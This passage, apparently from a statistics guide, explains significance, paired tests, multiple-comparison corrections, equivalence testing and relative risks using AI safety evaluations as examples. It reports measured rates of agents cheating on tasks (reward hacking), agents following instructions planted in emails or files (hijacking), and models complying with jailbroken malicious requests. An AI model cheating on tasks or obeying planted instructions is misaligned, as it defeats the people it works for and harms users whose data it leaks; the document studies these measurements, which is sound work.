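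The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Some news reports wrongly describe it as the share of scenarios in which the agent cheated. A model could score 4% by cheating in every run of one scenario and none of the runs of the others, or by cheating in 4% of the runs of every scenario.

Gray Swan's overview page gives the rates without run counts or intervals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan runs each variant five times, and that the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. If each scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model. But 125 equally weighted runs cannot produce Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, because five cheating runs give 4.0% and six give 4.8%, so the total is probably higher. If the interval is a 95% interval, it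 is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce.

The table gives z-scores from the two-proportion test for three of the gaps, under different assumptions about how many independent observations each model's rate is based on. The row for 25 observations counts each scenario as one, which would be right if all runs of a scenario always agreed.

| Independent observations per model | 0.8% against 4.1% | 4.1% against 50.9% | 50.9% against 62.8% |
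|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| 125 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 3.4 | 16.6 | 3.8 |

The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is far too large to plausibly be due to chance, even in the most pessimistic row. The other two gaps could be noise or well established, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell which. If GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 140 independent runs, their rates would correspond to about one and six cheating runs, and Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.12. So the data suggest that Astra cheats less but may not establish it, even though the observed rates differ by a factor of five.

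With this many runs, a significance test is very unlikely to detect the smaller gaps on the same page. GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 1.1%, 0.3 percentage points above Astra's. If those were the true rates, a test would need about 16,000 independent runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Why test for significance first

Suppose 20 models all have a true failure rate of 4% and each faces 125 independent tests. In a typical leaderboard, the best-scoring model would fail once and the worst-scoring would fail nine times, so the published rates would run from 0.8% to 7.2%. Buyers would choose the top model over the bottom one, and the top model's developer might credit a new training method. If the tester ran the tests again, the order would probably be very different.

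That imaginary leaderboard is the strongest case for testing significance before looking at effect sizes. The relative risk between its top and bottom is 9, which looks alarming but is due only to luck. People are good at finding reasons for a gap once they have seen it, and a significance test makes them check first whether there is anything to explain.

Intervals around each rate give some of the same protection, but they don't directly test whether two models differ, and they are easy to misuse. Gray Swan gives Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 8.0%, just above the top of the interval for Claude Opus 5.5. Neon's rate is uncertain too, so this doesn't settle the order of the two models. With 140 independent runs each, the z-score for the gap would be only 1.4.

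### Two models on the same prompts

The tests used so far treat the two models' results as separate samples. When both models were given the same prompts, an evaluator can do better by comparing their results prompt by prompt.

Evan Miller of Anthropic recommended this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper that much later work on AI evaluation cites. Miller also advised evaluators to report a standard error with every score, and to widen it when questions come in related groups, a correction that Chandrahas notes can more than triple it. To reduce noise, Miller suggested sampling several answers to each question or, where possible, using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. The last recommendation was to calculate before an evaluation whether it has enough questions to detect the difference of interest. (The normal curve behind Miller's standard errors is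 the target of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, which objects to it for small batteries.)

For results that are either pass or fail, the usual paired method is McNemar's test. Suppose models D and E face the same 1,000 prompts, and D fails 50 while E fails 35. Let b be the number of prompts that only D fails and c the number that only E fails. Prompts that both models pass or both fail provide no evidence about which model is worse, so the test ignores them. If the two failure rates were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and

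z = ( b − c ) / √( b + c )

The result depends on how much the two sets of failures overlap:

| Prompts both models fail | Only D fails | Only E fails | Gap | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 33 | 1.5 points | 1.7 |
| 15 | 35 | 20 | 1.5 points | 2.0 |
| 30 | 20 | 5 | 1.5 points | 3.0 |

The failure rates are the same in every row, and the ordinary unpaired test would give a z-score of 1.7 each time. With 30 shared failures, McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.004, because D was the model that failed in 20 of the 25 disagreements.

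The covariance explains the improvement. It measures how far the two models' failures occur together, and it is subtracted from the variance of the difference:

variance for one prompt = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2( p₁₂ − p₁p₂ )

Here p₁₂ is the share of prompts that both models fail, and p₁p₂ is the share expected if their failures were unrelated. The covariance is the difference between those two shares. In the bottom row it is 0.030 − 0.00175, or about 0.028, so pairing lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.90 to 0.50 percentage points. In the top row the overlap is about what chance would produce, so pairing does not reduce the standard error.

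Some prompts are harder than others for nearly every model, so real overlaps are often large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, looked at 40 comparisons between open-weight models and found that an unpaired calculation typically demanded 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, although Miller's own advice was to analyse paired differences.)

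Kotawala shows that one shortcut for planning a paired evaluation gives about half the number of tests needed when the gap between the models is small. The shortcut takes the number of tests per model that several common calculators give for an unpaired comparison and multiplies it by one minus the correlation between the models' results. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, it gives 515 questions, when the correct number is 1,028.

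Even a paired test cannot detect small gaps on a very small battery. If two models disagree on m prompts and every disagreement favors the same model, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ, which is 0.063 for five disagreements and 0.031 for six. Significance at the 0.05 level therefore requires at least six disagreements, so the smallest gap that can be significant on n prompts is 6/n. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a paper on choosing software agents, applies this rule to several benchmarks. AssistantBench had 33 shared tasks, so only a gap of at least 18.2 percentage points could be significant. The best and worst agents were 15.2 points apart, so no gap between agents on that leaderboard could have been significant.

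Six disagreements are enough for significance only if all six favor the same model. On a 48-task version of SWE-bench, a set of software problems, that makes the smallest significant gap 12.5 points, but competing agents often succeeded on different tasks. In the paper's simulations, the true gap had to be 20.7 points for an 80% chance of significance. In a safety test, even if one model never fails, the other must fail at least six of the shared prompts for the exact test to show a significant difference.

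### Correcting for many comparisons

Of the 20 identical models from earlier, the best failed one of its 125 tests and the worst failed nine. Fisher's exact test on this pair gives a p-value of 0.02, which is significant by the usual 5% threshold even though the models are the same. The result is misleading because someone picked this pair for being extreme, as with File Recovery in METR's table. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if no real differences existed, a 5% threshold would still flag nine or ten of them on average.

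The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/190, or 0.00026, and the false alarm would disappear. Holm's method puts the same limit on the chance of even one false alarm but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on up to the largest, which stays the same. No adjusted p-value may be lower than the one before it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences declared significant.

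Chandrahas applied Holm's method to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Nine models form 36 pairs. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant after the correction:

| Neighbouring models | Gap in accuracy | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
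| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |
| The other five pairs | 1.5 to 6.2 points | 0.0036 |

The finding is more fragile than it looks. An ordinary two-proportion test on the published accuracies gives the three pairs uncorrected p-values between 0.017 and 0.029, so they narrowly missed significance, and only because of the correction. Chandrahas used an unpaired test because the models' answers to individual questions were not public, and acknowledges that a paired test would probably find fewer unresolved gaps. A correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring models' results would be enough to make all eight gaps significant, and Kotawala found correlations between 0.45 and 0.99 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test. Ignoring any clustering by subject, the true number of unresolved gaps may well be zero.

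The p-values in the table are also a poor guide to the size of the gaps. The five significant gaps range from 1.5 to 6.2 points but share one adjusted p-value, probably because Chandrahas estimated p-values by randomly reshuffling the data, and about 10,000 reshuffles cannot produce a p-value below 0.0001. Multiplying that minimum by the 36 comparisons gives 0.0036. Three other pairs share an adjusted p-value of 0.065 because Holm's method carried the value for one pair over to the next two.

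How much to correct for multiple comparisons depends on the question. A company choosing between two particular models is making one comparison and need not correct for the other 189. Someone who scans the whole leaderboard for surprises should correct for all of them. The analyst has to choose the set of comparisons before seeing the results, or they could pick whichever set gives the answer they prefer. A stricter threshold also makes it easier to miss a model that really is worse, and in safety testing that may be a more serious mistake than a false alarm.

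### Can the battery detect the gap?

Kotawala proposes a different number for leaderboards to publish beside each gap. The first step is to calculate how many shared prompts, N*, a paired test would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% level:

N* = ( 2.80 × σ / δ )²

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single prompt, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. The resolution ratio is N/N*, the actual number of prompts divided by the number needed. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the ratio is at least 1.

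In the example with 30 shared failures, resolving the gap between models D and E takes 864 prompts. The test used 1,000, so the ratio of prompts used to prompts needed is 1.16 and the gap is resolved. If the models' failures had been unrelated, the test would have needed about 2,800 prompts and the ratio would have been about 0.35.

The standard is stricter than ordinary significance. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart. One version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version gave 0.054. The resolution ratio was about a half. If the true gap equaled the observed one, a repeat of the evaluation would show a significant difference only about half the time, though it would reverse the models' order only 2–3% of the time.

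Of the 40 comparisons across five models and four tasks, 11 were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. A Bonferroni correction raised the number to 14. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of nine neighbouring pairs were unresolved despite 12,032 questions, and allowing for clustering by subject raised that to six. Anyone who keeps checking for significance as data arrive will eventually find it by chance, which is a problem for leaderboards that continually add models. With a stricter threshold designed for continual checking, five of the nine pairs were unresolved.

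Leaderboards in other fields have similar problems. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) examined rankings of models that predict time series, such as electricity demand. On one leaderboard, the smallest difference that the data could reliably detect was 19 times the typical gap between adjacent models, and the data could not distinguish the models in any of the nine adjacent pairs in the top ten.

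The resolution ratio is useful because it shows at once how much larger the battery should have been. But for a single pair it is the squared z-score divided by 7.85, as Kotawala acknowledges in slightly different terms. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of prompts, which makes it a significance score, not an effect size.

The MMLU-Pro results show that a smaller gap can be more statistically significant than a larger one, even when every model has answered the same questions. The top two models were 1.18 points apart, and separating them took about 1,700 questions, before any allowance for clustering. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart, and separating them took 5,786. The top two answered nearly the same questions correctly, so their few disagreements were informative. The fifth and sixth disagreed much more often, which made the larger gap harder to establish.

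### The smallest difference worth acting on

Two more invented comparisons show what a significance test can leave unsettled. In the first, two models have failure rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, each on 100,000 tests. In the second, one model fails 2 of 40 tests and the other fails 6 of 40.

| | Large batteries | Small batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates | 1.0% and 1.2% | 5% and 15% |
| Risk difference | 0.2 points | 10 points |
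| Relative risk | 1.2 | 3 |
| z-score | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.1 to 0.3 points | −4 to 25 points |

Reporting only significant differences would mean including the first pair and dropping the second, even though the first difference is small and the second may be very large. A modest number of tests could also be enough to detect the second difference. If the true rates were 5% and 15%, about 140 tests per model would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

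A significance test can't settle whether a 0.2-point gap matters, because that depends on how often the agent runs and what each failure does. If a company runs an agent a million times a day, the gap means 2,000 extra failures a day. That could be intolerable if each failure deletes a customer's files, and trivial if each is a formatting error. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Gray Swan considers the right target for reward hacking to be close to 0%, because small rates add up. On that view, even small differences deserve attention if they are real.

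Evaluators can handle this by choosing the smallest difference worth acting on, Δ, before they see the results. It should depend on the harm from each failure, the number of uses and the resources needed to act. If the whole interval for the difference lies above Δ, the difference is large enough to act on. If it lies entirely between −Δ and Δ, the models are practically the same, even if the difference is significant. Otherwise the evaluator needs more tests. With Δ set at 1 point, the large-battery models in the table are practically the same, and the comparison between the small-battery models remains undecided. With Δ at 0.1 points, there is strong evidence that the difference between the large-battery models is worth acting on.

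An equivalence test formalizes the middle case. Its null hypothesis is that two models differ by at least Δ, whereas an ordinary test's null hypothesis is that they are equal. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one with the null hypothesis that the first model is worse by Δ or more and the other that it is better by Δ or more. Rejecting both at the 5% level establishes equivalence, and is the same as finding that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ.

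If one model fails 30 of 1,000 tests and another fails 32, the difference is nowhere near significant, but that doesn't show that the models are equally safe. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −1.1 to 1.5 points, which extends past a margin Δ of 1 point in both directions, so the equivalence test fails too. If both models had a true failure rate of 3%, each would need about 5,000 tests for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 1 point.

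When deciding whether to release a new model, what usually matters is only whether it is worse than the old one. A non-inferiority test checks whether the new model, if worse, is worse by less than Δ, and in the same example it needs about 3,600 tests per model. If a developer runs few tests, an ordinary significance test will probably show no significant increase in failures, which the developer can present as good news, but the model will probably not pass a non-inferiority test.

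### The dispute over statistical significance

Statisticians disagree about whether results should be called "significant" at all. In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a statement on p-values, its first on a specific matter of statistical practice. The association accepted that p-values can indicate how incompatible data are with a hypothesis. It also warned that they do not measure the size or importance of an effect, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

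In their 2019 editorial against the phrase "statistically significant", Ronald Wasserstein, Allen Schirm and Nicole Lazar argued that earlier warnings about it had failed. They objected to dividing results into two classes, because readers then treat one class as true and important and dismiss the other. They did not want to ban p-values.

Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane made the same case in *Nature* that month, with more than 800 signatories. They cited two studies of whether certain anti-inflammatory drugs cause an irregular heartbeat. Both found a relative risk of 1.2. One had an interval from 3% lower to 48% higher risk, so it was not significant, while the other had an interval from 9% to 33% higher risk, so it was. The researchers who ran the less precise study concluded that the two conflicted. The related mistake of treating a non-significant result as evidence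 of no effect appeared in about half of a sample of 791 journal articles.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies the reliability of science, replied that abandoning significance thresholds would make it easier to claim anything. Researchers whose favourite hypothesis fails are more likely to be embarrassed under a rule fixed in advance than under a flexible reading of the evidence. Amrhein and colleagues believed that the threshold itself encouraged bias, because researchers choose data and methods that get them past it and journals then publish exaggerated effects. They argued that costs, benefits and probabilities are a better basis for yes-or-no decisions than significance.

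The association's task force took the other side in 2021. It defended properly used p-values and argued that much of the controversy comes from a poor understanding of uncertainty and of the effects of making many comparisons. It considered thresholds helpful when a decision is necessary, but said that people should set them according to the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. Critics of significance respond that proper use is too rare to be the standard for judging the method. Lytsy and colleagues found misunderstandings among trained professionals, which supports the critics' view.

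Neither side defends sorting models by p-value, and the task force itself said that significance is not necessarily a measure of practical importance. For AI safety, the remaining dispute is whether a fixed threshold should decide if a model passes. Ioannidis's argument for a fixed threshold is strong here because developers often test their own models and have a financial reason to explain away a bad result. The critics' argument against one is also strong, because a threshold for "significantly worse" lets a model pass when the test battery is too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority test with a published margin answers both objections better than an ordinary significance test does, because the developer cannot change the margin afterwards and having too few tests will usually count against the model.

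## "Twelve times more likely": reading relative risks in safety tests

A margin like Δ limits the difference between two failure rates, but public summaries of safety tests often give a ratio instead. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government, published a prominent example in September 2025. CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

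NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results on two kinds of attack. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents running R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average "12 times more likely" than the US frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In jailbreaking, someone words a request to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

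These percentages come from a different test and are not the rates behind the hijacking ratio, even though 94 divided by 8 is also about 12.

### The rates behind the 12

NIST's announcement gives no hijacking rates, numbers of tasks or attempts, or intervals. But a rate can't exceed 100%, so if R1-0528's average rate was 12 times the US models' average, the US average was at most about 8%.

Press coverage of the full evaluation gives rates for single tasks. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 tried to send a user's two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models, a relative risk of about 9. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports that V3.1 followed instructions to send phishing emails in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 0%. The relative risk here is undefined because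 GPT-5's rate is zero. Cybernews also reports that CAISI cautioned that the results were preliminary and limited to specific domains.

The words "on average" don't make clear what CAISI averaged, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a benchmark has two hijacking tasks. On the first, model X fails 48% of the time and the reference model 24%, a ratio of 2. On the second, X fails 22% of the time and the reference 1%, a ratio of 22. The average of the two ratios is 12. If we average the rates first, X fails 35% of the time and the reference 12.5%, a ratio of 2.8. Averaging the ratios gives the most weight to tasks on which the reference rarely fails. If GPT-5's zero is exact, CAISI can't have calculated a ratio for every task and pair of models, because some would require dividing by zero, so it probably averaged some of the rates before dividing.

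An average also mixes harms of very different severity. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an earlier experiment in which attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 57% of the time across five tasks. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and some attacks succeeded far more often than others.

### Four effect sizes from one pair of rates

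The jailbreaking result, 94% against 8%, can be expressed in at least four ways:

| Effect size | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 94% − 8% | 86 points |
| Relative risk of complying, DeepSeek to US | 94 / 8 | 11.75 |
| Relative risk of a safe response, US to DeepSeek | 92 / 6 | 15.3 |
| Odds ratio of complying, DeepSeek to US | (94 / 6) / (8 / 92) | 180 |

All four are correct, but "180 times as likely to comply" would be false, because odds are not probabilities. The odds ratio is the product of the two relative risks:

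odds ratio = (p₁ / p₂) × [ (1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁) ]

The second factor is close to 1 when failures are rare, but here it is 15.3 because DeepSeek's model seldom gave a safe response.

The two relative risks also respond differently to the same improvement. If the US models halved their compliance rate to 4%, the relative risk of complying would double to 23.5, while the relative risk of a safe response would rise only from 15.3 to 16. A developer who wants to advertise the improvement would naturally report the first. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting safe responses instead of failures only replaces it with its reciprocal.

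The effect size also depends on the reference rate. Ticong reports that US models complied with 5% to 12% of jailbroken requests. (Ticong's range for DeepSeek, 95% to 100%, does not include NIST's 94%, so the two sources may describe different sets of requests.) Compared with 5%, a rate of 94% gives a relative risk of 19 and an odds ratio of about 300. Compared with 12%, it gives a relative risk of 8 and an odds ratio of 115. The risk difference changes much less, from 89 to 82 points.

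A relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by the reference rate. With a reference rate of 8%, the maximum is 12.5, so 11.75 is close to the maximum. Stronger attacks lower the maximum by raising the reference rate. In CAISI's work on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attacks developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. With a reference rate of 81%, even a model that always fails has a relative risk of only about 1.2. A ratio of 12 between two models under one set of attacks may therefore not hold under others.

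Percentages of tasks solved can cause a similar confusion. According to NIST's announcement, the best US model solves "over 20% more tasks" than the best DeepSeek model in software engineering and cybersecurity. This appears to be a ratio, not a difference in percentage points. In a table that CAISI published later with its evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, Opus 4 solves 66.7% of one set of software problems and DeepSeek V3.1 solves 54.8%. The difference is 12 percentage points, which means Opus 4 solves 22% more tasks.

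### Which one to use

The risk difference is usually the most useful measure for a company choosing between two models, because multiplying it by the number of attacks gives the number of extra failures. Over 1,000 hijacking attempts like those in the login-code test, a model that fails 37% of the time will fail about 330 more times than one that fails 4% of the time.

This calculation requires an estimate of how often attacks happen. CAISI's 94% is the share of malicious, jailbroken requests that the model answered. If one in 10,000 of all requests is of that kind, the 86-point difference comes to 86 extra harmful answers per million requests. The relative risk stays at about 12 however rare such requests are, provided that both models receive the same mix of requests and only the malicious, jailbroken ones produce harmful answers. It is therefore the better summary for a tester who does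 not know how people will use the models.

A relative risk is also easier to apply to other systems, if there is reason to expect it to stay stable. If a company has measured a 0.5% hijacking rate in its own system and is considering a model with a relative risk of 4 compared with its current one, it can expect a rate of about 2%. But the ratio of 12 in CAISI's results would be a poor basis for a forecast in a system with a 20% hijacking rate, since it would give a rate of 240%.

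Applying an odds ratio to a baseline rate never gives a rate above 100%, which makes odds ratios useful for combining results from tasks of different difficulty. CAISI used an odds scale in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities, assuming that a model's odds of success on a task depend on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. Every 400 points on this scale correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the odds ratio between them is 10^(460/400), or about 14.

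| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, if the odds ratio is 14 | Ratio of the chances |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 93% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 99.6% | 1.05 |

One odds ratio describes all three rows, which no single ratio of chances could do. But few readers think in odds, so an analyst who calculates with an odds ratio should convert the result back into rates before publishing it.

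None of these comparisons shows whether the safer model is safe enough. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, but every model was hijacked at least once. A model that fails against 4% of attacks may not deter an attacker who can keep trying, even if a rival model fails much more often.

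### When the reference rate is tiny

The same relative risk can describe very different amounts of harm:

| Failure rates | Relative risk | Risk difference | Extra failures per million tests | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% and 8% | 12 | 86 points | 860,000 | 180 |
| 12% and 1% | 12 | 11 points | 110,000 | 13.5 |
| 0.12% and 0.01% | 12 | 0.11 points | 1,100 | 12 |

A headline of "12 times more likely" would fit every row, including the last, where both models pass more than 99.8% of their tests. If the reference model's failure rate in that row fell from 0.01% to 0.001%, the ratio would rise from 12 to 120, even though the other model had not changed and the number of extra failures per million tests had risen only from 1,100 to 1,190.

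A ratio draws attention to small differences in catastrophic failure rates, while "0.11 points" might not. Publishing both rates is sensible because readers can then calculate any of the effect sizes. Tiny reference rates also create a statistical problem because they usually rest on very few failures.

### An interval for the relative risk

A relative risk cannot fall below zero but can be very large, so its uncertainty is lopsided. Analysts therefore calculate the interval on a logarithmic scale, where 12 and 1/12 are equally far from 1, and then convert it back.

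A small error in a rate changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the rate. The standard error of ln p̂ is therefore about

√( p̂(1 − p̂) / n ) / p̂ = √( 1/k − 1/n )

The logarithm of a relative risk is the difference between two such logarithms. If the two batteries are independent, their variances add up:

standard error of ln(relative risk) = √( 1/k₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/k₂ − 1/n₂ )

The 95% interval runs from the relative risk divided by f to the relative risk multiplied by f, where f = exp(1.96 × standard error).

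Suppose one model fails 12 of 100 tests and another fails 1 of 100. The relative risk is 12. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/12 − 1/100 + 1/1 − 1/100), or 1.03, so f is e^(1.96 × 1.03), or about 7.5. Dividing and multiplying 12 by f gives a 95% interval from 1.6 to 91. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.003, so there is strong evidence that the first model is worse, but how much worse is very uncertain. The interval is also approximate because the counts are so small. If a reviewer found one more failure by the second model, the relative risk would drop from 12 to 6.

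| Failures and tests, first model | Failures and tests, second model | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 12 | 1.6–91 |
| 12 of 10,000 | 1 of 10,000 | 12 | 1.6–92 |
| 60 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 12 | 4.9–30 |
| 120 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 12 | 6.3–23 |

When failures are rare, the width of the confidence interval depends mainly on the number of failures (k), because 1/k is much larger than 1/n, where n is the number of tests. Running a hundred times as many tests with the same failure counts would leave the interval almost unchanged, so even 10,000 tests don't guarantee a precise ratio.

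The width of the interval usually depends most on the smaller of the two failure counts, so extra tests help much more on the model that seldom fails. Suppose one model fails 12 of 100 tests and the other fails 1 of 100. If the tester gives the worse model 1,000 tests and it fails 120, the interval narrows only slightly, to between 1.7 and 85. If the tester instead gives the safer model 1,000 tests and it fails 10, the interval narrows to between 5.3 and 27.

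The invented models A and B from the beginning have a relative risk of 2, and the interval is 1.1 to 3.6. The data are therefore compatible with A failing anywhere from slightly more often than B to more than three times as often.

The three effect sizes also have intervals of very different widths. If CAISI's 94% and 8% each came from 100 independent requests, the interval would be 76 to 91 points for the difference, 6 to 23 for the relative risk, and 60 to 540 for the odds ratio. All three would support the conclusion that R1-0528 complied far more often, but the figure of 12 would be only a rough estimate. If the 100 included repeated runs of the same request, all three intervals would be wider, as they were for failure rates.

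### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI's published evaluations of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro give no hijacking or jailbreaking rates. The next comparable results are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model released in June 2026. Its hijacking test, HijackEval, is a new benchmark, so the rates cannot show whether the gap CAISI found in 2025 has narrowed.

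The researchers tested 31 publicly available attacks and picked the most effective one against each model for each combination of four malicious tasks and three routes (emails, calendar events and documents). They selected the attacks on one set of scenarios and measured success on another, so that lucky attacks would not inflate the result. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, but not as long as the closed US models. This second test covered only one malicious task and one route.

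CAISI charted the attack success rates with standard errors instead of leading with a ratio, which is an improvement on the 2025 announcement. Some of the test sets were too small to give a useful ratio. The one for malicious cybersecurity requests had 30 prompts. If one model complied with ten of them and another with one, the relative risk would be 10, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 73.

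Anthropic tested the next version, GLM-5.3, in September 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. A relative risk can't be calculated because the Claude rate is zero, but the observed differences of 64 to 100 percentage points are clear enough. Anthropic competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, so there is reason to want the counts behind these percentages and an independent repetition.

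### AILuminate: turning a ratio into a grade

AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, uses relative risk in its grading. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. Version 1.0 has an official set of 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Developers can practise on a separate set of the same size. The prompts imitate naive users and users who know a few simple tricks, but not expert attackers.

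A group of AI models judges whether each response violates the benchmark's rules. The percentage of violating responses is the system's score, and dividing it by the score of a reference system gives a relative risk. MLCommons uses the same multiples on its website:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of all responses |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate |
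| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

The reference combines the two best-scoring "accessible" models, meaning fairly open ones with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For the overall grade and for each hazard, the benchmark uses the higher of the two models' violation rates. This guarantees that at least two accessible models receive a grade of Good or better.

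Ghosh and colleagues identify three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the evaluator and random variation in a system's responses. They calculate an error band only for the evaluator's mistakes, which they consider the largest source, and acknowledge that the band can span several grades. The grade depends on the observed ratio, with no allowance for sampling error. MLCommons' public results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, does warn readers of "significant variance".

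With 12,000 prompts, sampling error is modest but still matters near a boundary. Suppose the reference violates the rules in 240 responses, or 2%. A system with 359 violations has a ratio just below 1.5 and is rated Good. One more violation brings the ratio to exactly 1.5, which is Fair in the paper's table but still Good by the website's wording, which describes Fair as "more than" 1.5 times the reference. The interval for a ratio of 1.5 is about 1.3 to 1.8, far wider than the difference one violation makes.

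The grades for individual hazards are much less certain, because each has only 1,000 prompts:

| Violations by the system / reference | Ratio | Grade | 95% interval for the ratio | Grades the interval touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 20 | 1.5 | Fair | 0.9–2.6 | Good, Fair |
| 15 / 5 | 3 | Poor | 1.1–8.2 | Good, Fair, Poor |

If a system's true ratio is 1.4 and the reference rate is 2%, its correct grade is Good. But if MLCommons tested both systems again, it would get a Fair or worse by chance about 40% of the time on a single hazard and about 20% of the time on the overall grade.

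These calculations treat the prompts and the two systems' results as independent. Overlapping failures on the shared prompts would make the ratio more precise, but clustering would make it less so, since MLCommons allowed its suppliers to write some prompts as variants of one original. (Judge errors need separate treatment, but wrongly flagging the same share of safe responses from both systems would pull the ratio towards 1.)

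The Excellent grade doesn't depend on a reference system, but it still relies on small counts. For a single hazard, it allows one violation in 1,000 responses. The exact confidence interval for that result runs from nearly zero to 0.56%, so a system whose true rate is several times the limit could still earn the grade. Overall, the limit is 12 violations in 12,000 responses, which gives an interval of 0.05% to 0.17%.

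MLCommons could deal with the boundary problem by publishing the counts and an interval beside each grade, or by giving a better grade only when the whole interval clears the boundary. The second option would make it less likely that a system gets a better grade by luck, but it would also deny that grade to some systems that deserve it, especially on single hazards.

A system's grade can also change when the system does not. A chatbot that violates the rules in 2.5% of responses gets a Good if the reference rate is 2% and a Fair if it is 1%. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and regard the rising standard as an advantage. But a buyer who sees a chatbot fall from Good to Fair since last year may be seeing an improvement in the reference, not a decline in the chatbot. If the reference rate ever fell to 0.2%, the Very Good grade would disappear, because its cutoff,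 half the reference rate, would equal the 0.1% cutoff for Excellent.

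## Drug side-effect reports: scores that combine size and evidence

AILuminate's grades depend on an observed ratio, no matter how few violations it is based on. Drug regulators faced the same problem on a much larger scale, and statisticians responded with scores that combine the size of an excess of side-effect reports with the amount of data.

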